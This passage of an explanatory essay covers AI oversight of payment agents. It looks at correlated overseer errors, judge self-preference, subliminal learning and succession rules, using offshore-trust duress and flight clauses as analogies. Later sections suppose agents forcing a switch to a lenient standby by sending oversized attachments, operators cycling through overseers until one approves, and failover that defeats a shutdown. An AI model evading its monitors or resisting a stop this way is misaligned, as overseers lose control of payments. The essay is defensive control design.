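0.025 + 0.975 × (3*q*² × (1 − *q*) + *q*³) ≈ 0.027

The panel therefore misses about 2.7% of harmful actions, nearly four times as many as it would if the errors were independent. The table shows the results for other shares, assuming ten harmful actions a day.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Majority misses | One harmful approval every | If all three must approve |
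|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 14 days | 800 days |
| 10% | 1.1% | 9 days | 20 days |
| 25% | 1.7% | 6 days | 8 days |
| 50% | 2.7% | 4 days | 4 days |
| All | 5% | 2 days | 2 days |

Shared errors weaken the English rule of unanimity most. With independent errors, the rule almost eliminates harmful approvals, but if even 10% of misses have a common cause, the interval between harmful approvals falls from 800 days to 20. Adding overseers does not solve the problem. If half the misses have a common cause, a majority of five would still miss 2.5%, because all five share those misses.

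The company can use its daily fake payments to measure how much two overseers' errors overlap. Over a month of 750 fakes, two overseers with independent errors would both miss about two. If half their misses had a common cause, they would both miss about 19, and *k* would be about 0.49. The company should choose new panel members partly by *k*, and prefer a model with a slightly higher error rate if its errors are different.

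Filling an empty seat with a copy of another overseer can be worse than leaving it empty. Suppose three overseers from different providers make independent errors, and the company replaces one with a copy of another. If the copy always votes like the original, the panel misses 5% of harmful actions, the same as a panel with a passive member. If the seat were left empty and two approvals were still required, the panel would miss only 0.25%, but it would block about twice as many harmless actions.

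Correlated errors can hurt honest suppliers too. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Similarly, if one overseer blocks a supplier's unusual but genuine invoice, a second model asked to review it may block it too.

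### Judging the work of a similar model

The payment agents and their overseer can also share a model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes what researchers call self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to favour its own output over other models'. Panickssery and colleagues were among those who documented it in 2024.

A judge might rank its own answers highly simply because they are good. To rule this out, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares a judge's ranking of its own answer to medical questions with outside judges' ranking of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much.

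Hiding which model wrote an answer did very little to reduce the bias, as the judges still favoured their own answers. Showing them the models' names reduced the bias by about 8%, although the researchers had expected it to grow. So the payment company can't solve the problem by hiding from the overseer which model the agents run on.

The bias extends to models that merely make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's,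 although the Llama model had been right more often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

This does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Proving it would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. But Kim and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

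An agent that handles payments could believe a forged letter about a supplier's new bank account, and an overseer with the same weights could believe it too. Hiding the agent's written explanation from the overseer would remove one source of persuasion, but both would still rely on the letter. Requiring a phone call to the supplier before any change of account would help more, because it brings in new information.

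Using a copy as the replacement also weakens the review of past approvals. Overseer 8 was expected to find 28 or 29 of the 30 harmful payments that overseer 7 had approved, assuming their errors were independent. A copy with the same fault would find almost none. A copy without the fault would find about 25, because this model normally misses the other five. The company should give this review to a different model, even if it makes a copy the new overseer.

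### Training a successor on old verdicts

The company has a record of every decision overseer 7 made and might want to use it to train a new overseer. The new one could learn to approve the kinds of payments that overseer 7 wrongly approved. Removing those payments from the training data may not prevent this.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design, the researchers told a teacher model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The data never mentioned cats, yet the student sometimes acquired the obsession and even included "Purrfect!" in its answers.

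Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They did not see it when teacher and student came from different base models. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, the risk depends on how the company trains its new overseer.

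An overseer's leniency may not spread the way a harmless trait like a fondness for cats does. The effect also requires training, so overseer 8 does not acquire overseer 7's traits this way by reading its log, although false notes in the log can still mislead it. But the company should not fine-tune a copy on the verdicts of an overseer it removed for misbehaviour, even after deleting every verdict that looks wrong.

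A different model may also learn more from overseer 7's sound verdicts than a copy would. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The strong models' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points from 75.1%, with larger gains when the two models were less alike before training. The researchers attribute these larger gains to knowledge that the weaker model has and the stronger one lacks. To preserve overseer 7's knowledge of suppliers, the company can train a different model on verdicts from before the fault began.

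### Choosing the standby

The standby has to take over before anyone knows where the fault is. Suppose the best available model from another provider misses 8% of harmful actions, while a healthy copy of the current overseer misses 5%. After a crash, the different model would let through 0.3 more harmful actions a day than the copy, which costs $2,520 at $8,400 each. But if the fault is in the weights and the copy would miss 30%, the different model lets through 2.2 fewer a day and saves $18,480. The different model is therefore the better standby if the chance that a copy shares the fault is above

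2,520 / (2,520 + 18,480) = 12%

The chance is probably well below this after an ordinary crash and probably well above it after an overseer has failed two tests, unless the engineers already know that something in the conversation made the overseer fail.

The company can keep both a copy of the overseer and a different model on standby. The payment system starts the copy if the overseer stops answering, and switches to the different model if the overseer fails a test. If the copy crashes within minutes, the same faulty or malicious invoice probably crashed both. The different model should then take over, and a person should look at that invoice before any overseer reads it again.

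## Replacement clauses used to escape control

A company with a tested standby and automatic suspension can replace a good overseer in seconds, as fast as a bad one. Some settlors have written succession rules that use replacement to escape a court's control. When a court orders a trustee or protector to do something, that person loses office, and someone beyond the court's reach takes over.

### Duress clauses and flight clauses

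A duress clause lists events, usually including court orders, that count as pressure on a trustee or protector. Alper Law's *The Duress Clause in Cook Islands Trusts* explains that the trustee must then ignore instructions from the person under pressure, and that person's powers, including any power to replace the trustee, pass to a successor in another jurisdiction. Such a clause can have an honest use, such as protecting the grandchildren if kidnappers forced the brother to sign away the flats. It becomes a problem when it treats a court order the same way as a kidnapper's threat.

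A flight clause (or "flee clause") moves the whole trust to another country. After a trigger such as a war or a hurricane, the trustee retires and one in the new country takes over, and the law that governs the trust usually changes too. Broad triggers can take effect by accident. Ogier's *Is it time for the flee clause to come in from the cold?* (2024) gives the example of Bermuda, where a state of emergency declared after the governor's assassination in the 1970s triggered the clauses in some trusts. The lawyer Matthew Howson reports in *How to use a flee clause in a trust* that he has seen deeds under which a trustee had arguably resigned automatically without anyone noticing. He adds that leaving the decision to people brings back the delay the clause was meant to avoid.

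American tax law treats flight clauses differently depending on what triggers them. Under the IRS's *Residence of Trusts and Estates* (1999), a trust counts as domestic only if an American court can supervise it. A trust fails this test if it would leave the country when an American court tried to supervise it, but it can still pass if it would leave only after a foreign invasion or widespread confiscation.

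The payment company can sort its own triggers in the same way. A crash or a failed test should bring in the standby, but an order from someone entitled to stop the system should not.

### The Andersons' trust

Denyse and Michael Anderson ran a telemarketing company that sold investments in late-night television adverts. Its telemarketers promised a 50% return in 60 to 90 days, but the scheme paid early investors with later investors' money. The company kept an estimated $6.3 million in commission, according to *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. A Cook Islands trust held the Andersons' commissions. They were among its beneficiaries, served as co-trustees with a local company called AsiaCiti, and were also its protectors.

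In April 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, sued the Andersons, and a court in Nevada ordered them to bring the money back to the United States. In May they faxed AsiaCiti an instruction to send it. AsiaCiti refused, replying that the court's order was an event of duress, which had ended the couple's trusteeship. The Andersons tried appointing their children as trustees, but AsiaCiti removed the children too. The couple then told the court that they could not comply.

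The FTC then revealed that the Andersons were the trust's protectors, and the Andersons immediately tried to resign. The judges took this as a sign that they knew how much power the role gave them. Under the deed, a court order counted as duress only if the protector thought it threatened the trustee's control of the property, and the protector's certificate of whether there was duress was conclusive. So the Andersons could have certified that there was no duress and had the money returned. They had also obtained more than $1 million from the trust to pay their taxes.

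Inability to obey an order is normally a defence to contempt of court, but the person who claims it has to prove it. The Ninth Circuit set an especially high standard of proof for trusts of this kind, because an instruction to a foreign trustee may be a charade. The court upheld the finding of contempt, for which the Andersons had spent about six months in jail. It did not decide whether people can use an inability they created on purpose as a defence.

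Later events make it less certain that the couple could have complied. Mondaq's *International Tax and Offshore Trust News* (2000), a newsletter by AsiaCiti's own group, gives the trustee's side. In December 1998, the FTC had the jailed Andersons sign documents replacing AsiaCiti with a company that the FTC owned. The Cook Islands court declared the replacement invalid because the Andersons, as protectors, had made it for the benefit of the FTC, an "Excluded Person" under the deed. The only document it accepted was their resignation as protectors. The FTC had to sue in the Cook Islands and finally got $1.2 million from the trust, although an American court had by then entered a $20 million judgment against the couple.

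The court in Nevada could jail the Andersons but could not reach the money. An executive of the payment company might have the same problem if the standby runs in an account that only an outside provider can switch off. Disciplining the engineer who set this up would not stop the payments. The company therefore needs a stop control in the payment system, where the money leaves.

### Pugachev's trustees

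Sergei Pugachev founded a Russian bank that collapsed, and the bank and its liquidator claimed more than $1 billion from him, according to the High Court of England and Wales' *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others* (2017). Between 2011 and 2013 he had put about $95 million of assets into five New Zealand trusts, according to Collas Crill's *Illusory trusts and sham trusts*. He was the trusts' protector and also a beneficiary, along with his partner and his children.

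HSF Kramer's *English High Court finds settlor retained beneficial ownership* (2017) sets out Pugachev's powers. He could dismiss a trustee "with or without cause", and the trustees needed his consent to distribute property, add or remove beneficiaries, or change the deed. Mr Justice Birss found that nothing in the deeds stopped Pugachev from using these powers purely for himself. Pugachev could block every payment to his family and replace any trustee who resisted with a more obedient one. Birss concluded that Pugachev had never really given the assets away, so the trustees held them for him alone. The judge would have declared the trusts shams if the deeds had meant anything else.

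McDermott's *Balance of Power* objects that these powers were not unusual, and that Pugachev could veto payments to others but could not pay himself. This is true of each power separately, but the judge was concerned with the combination. The judge thought that powers this wide would be compatible with a real trust only if the protector could not benefit from it. Macfarlanes' *Is it a sham?* says the same powers may be personal in one protector's hands and fiduciary in another's. A company that audits its replacement rules should therefore check who holds each power and what that person or system stands to gain.

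The deeds also contained a duress clause. If a court forced Pugachev to act against his will, his son Victor would replace him as protector. Birss called this "an attempt to make the trust judgment proof".

Pugachev had used his power of removal two years earlier. NZ Herald reports that the lawyers who were directors of the trustee companies came to think a fellow director, an old associate of Pugachev's, was working for him at the beneficiaries' expense, and removed her. A week later, Pugachev and his son replaced the trustee companies with four others, all of which had her as a director. The old trustees asked a New Zealand court whether the replacement was valid. Mr Justice Heath held that it was, because Pugachev had lost confidence in the old trustees and nobody contested his evidence or his son's.

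### Alarms that help the supervised system

Pugachev could dismiss the trustees who were supposed to be independent of him. The payment agents would be in a similar position if they could get a strict overseer suspended, and they don't need a formal power to do this. If the standby takes over whenever the overseer fails to answer within ten seconds, an agent can cause a switch by attaching a 400-page contract to an invoice.

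Suppose a lenient standby misses 20% of harmful actions instead of 5%, and wrongly blocks 20 harmless ones a day instead of 100. Each day under the standby, the agents complete about 80 more legitimate payments, but 1.5 more harmful actions get through. At $8,400 each, those cost $12,600. If the company trains its agents to complete as many payments as possible, the training may reward long attachments, even though nobody planned this and no agent has anything like a motive to escape supervision.

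The company should give the agents no power to remove an overseer and should not act on their complaints alone. But the agents may be the first to notice a real fault, so the payment system could respond to a complaint by sending the overseer a short test action. If this takes another ten seconds, it delays only one or two actions, since one arrives every 8.6 seconds. The test does not help if the agents have made the overseer too slow by sending it too much text. To prevent this, the company has to limit the length of requests and send longer ones to a person, who may take hours.

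Another safeguard is to make the standby at least as strict as the overseer, so that the agents gain nothing from a false alarm. Such a standby will wrongly block more payments during real failures, but this is probably acceptable because it serves only for short periods.

### Replacing overseers until one approves

The people who run the agents can misuse replacement too. Suppose the head of payments wants a large transfer to go out today, and the overseer blocks it. If the head can replace the overseer and resubmit the transfer, a harmful transfer needs only one mistaken approval to go through. The chance of a mistaken approval rises with each overseer the head tries, following the same formula as the chance of finding a bad approval in a sample.

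The table shows results under the assumption that each overseer misses 5% of harmful actions, including the case where half of the misses have a common cause.

| Overseers tried | Harmful transfer approved, independent errors | Harmful transfer approved, half the misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |

Shared errors weaken a panel of overseers, but they make replacement less useful for escaping control, because a successor that resembles the first overseer is less likely to change the answer. Choosing a very different successor helps find faults, but it also helps anyone shopping around for a favorable answer.

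The simplest defence is to keep the old overseer's blocks in force after it is replaced. The new overseer can judge new actions, but only a person can release an irreversible payment that the old one blocked. A normal overseer blocks about 109 actions a day, of which five or six are irreversible, so a person who spends ten minutes on each irreversible one would need about 55 minutes to review a day's worth after a replacement. The rule fails if the old overseer was blocking everything, because the person would then have to review all 500 of the day's irreversible payments. In that case, the protector should be able to send them to the new overseer after confirming from the test results that the old one was at fault.

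A limit on replacements catches a more patient operator, who wants a lenient overseer in general and not just one approval. At the daily tests' false-alarm rate, the company should expect about one automatic suspension every three months. Three or more in 30 days would happen by chance in about one month in 200. The company could therefore allow two automatic suspensions in any 30 days and require a person to decide about a third, which probably means the tests are broken or somebody is provoking alarms. Restarting the same model after a crash should not count toward the limit, because a company with a crash a week would then reach it in most months.

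The limit reduces continuity when three real failures happen close together. If the third happens at 3 a.m. and the committee meets at 9 a.m., about 125 irreversible actions wait an average of three hours, while about 2,375 reversible ones go ahead unreviewed under limited operation.

### What a record of reasons can catch

The company can also require whoever replaces an overseer to write down why. This takes perhaps half an hour and can wait until afterwards in an emergency, so it barely delays the replacement. But Pugachev's case shows how little such a record may prove. Heath was given a reason, loss of confidence, but had only one side's evidence for it. Two years later, an English court considered the trusts as a whole and found that Pugachev had controlled the assets all along.

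So the payment system should add facts that the person writing the reasons cannot choose. It could list every payment the old overseer blocked in its last week, who requested each one, and what the new overseer did with it. The reader of this list should look for large payments requested by the person who ordered the replacement, and must not work for that person's department. A high approval rate after the change would not prove abuse, because about 100 of the 109 actions a normal overseer blocks in a day are harmless, and a good successor would approve nearly all of the harmless ones.

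### A shutdown that stays in force

Automatic succession can also defeat a shutdown when nobody intends to resist it. Suppose the finance director learns that the agents are paying forged invoices and orders engineers to switch off the overseer so that no more payments are approved. Ten seconds later, the payment system detects that the overseer is not responding and activates the standby. If the standby also fails to recognise the forgeries, the payments resume. The Andersons' trust worked in much the same way, because an order removed the people it was addressed to and left a successor in charge.

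The payment system therefore has to distinguish a failed overseer from one that someone deliberately stopped. The company can mark a deliberate stop with a stop entry in the registry, the program that records which overseer is in office. While the entry is there, the registry issues no lease to any overseer, and the payment system checks for the entry before it sends money. Engineers can still start and test a standby, but it cannot approve anything until an authorised person removes the entry.

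A court applied a similar order of priority to Pugachev's trusts. The judge, Heath, held that the new trustees were validly in office but could not receive the assets until the London courts changed an order freezing them. NZ Herald reports that England's Court of Appeal had by then extended the freeze to the trusts themselves.

The counterpart of a flight clause is a backup data centre that starts the agents and a standby overseer when the main data centre goes offline. If the finance director stops the agents by cutting off the main data centre, the backup may restart them. Both sites therefore need to read the stop entry in the registry, and a site that cannot read it should send no payments. A broken connection to the registry would then also stop payments that nobody wanted to stop, and an hour's break would delay about 417 actions.

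Giving shutdown priority also makes a mistaken or malicious shutdown more damaging, because no standby can take over. A false stop from 3 a.m. to 9 a.m. would delay 2,500 actions. I still think one authorised person should be enough to stop the system, and two should have to agree to restart it. Requiring two people for a shutdown could prevent some false stops, but these only delay payments, whereas a fraudster who forces an engineer to restart payments may get the money.

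If the company authorises three people who are as easy to reach at night as the committee's members, someone can almost always stop the system. But on about one night in ten, the company could not reach the two people needed to restart it before morning, even if the reason for the stop was harmless. Authorising a fourth person would raise the chance of reaching two to 97%.

The company should also rehearse the shutdown with the standby switched on, so that engineers can see whether anything starts up again. A ten-minute rehearsal at a quiet hour would delay at most about 70 actions.
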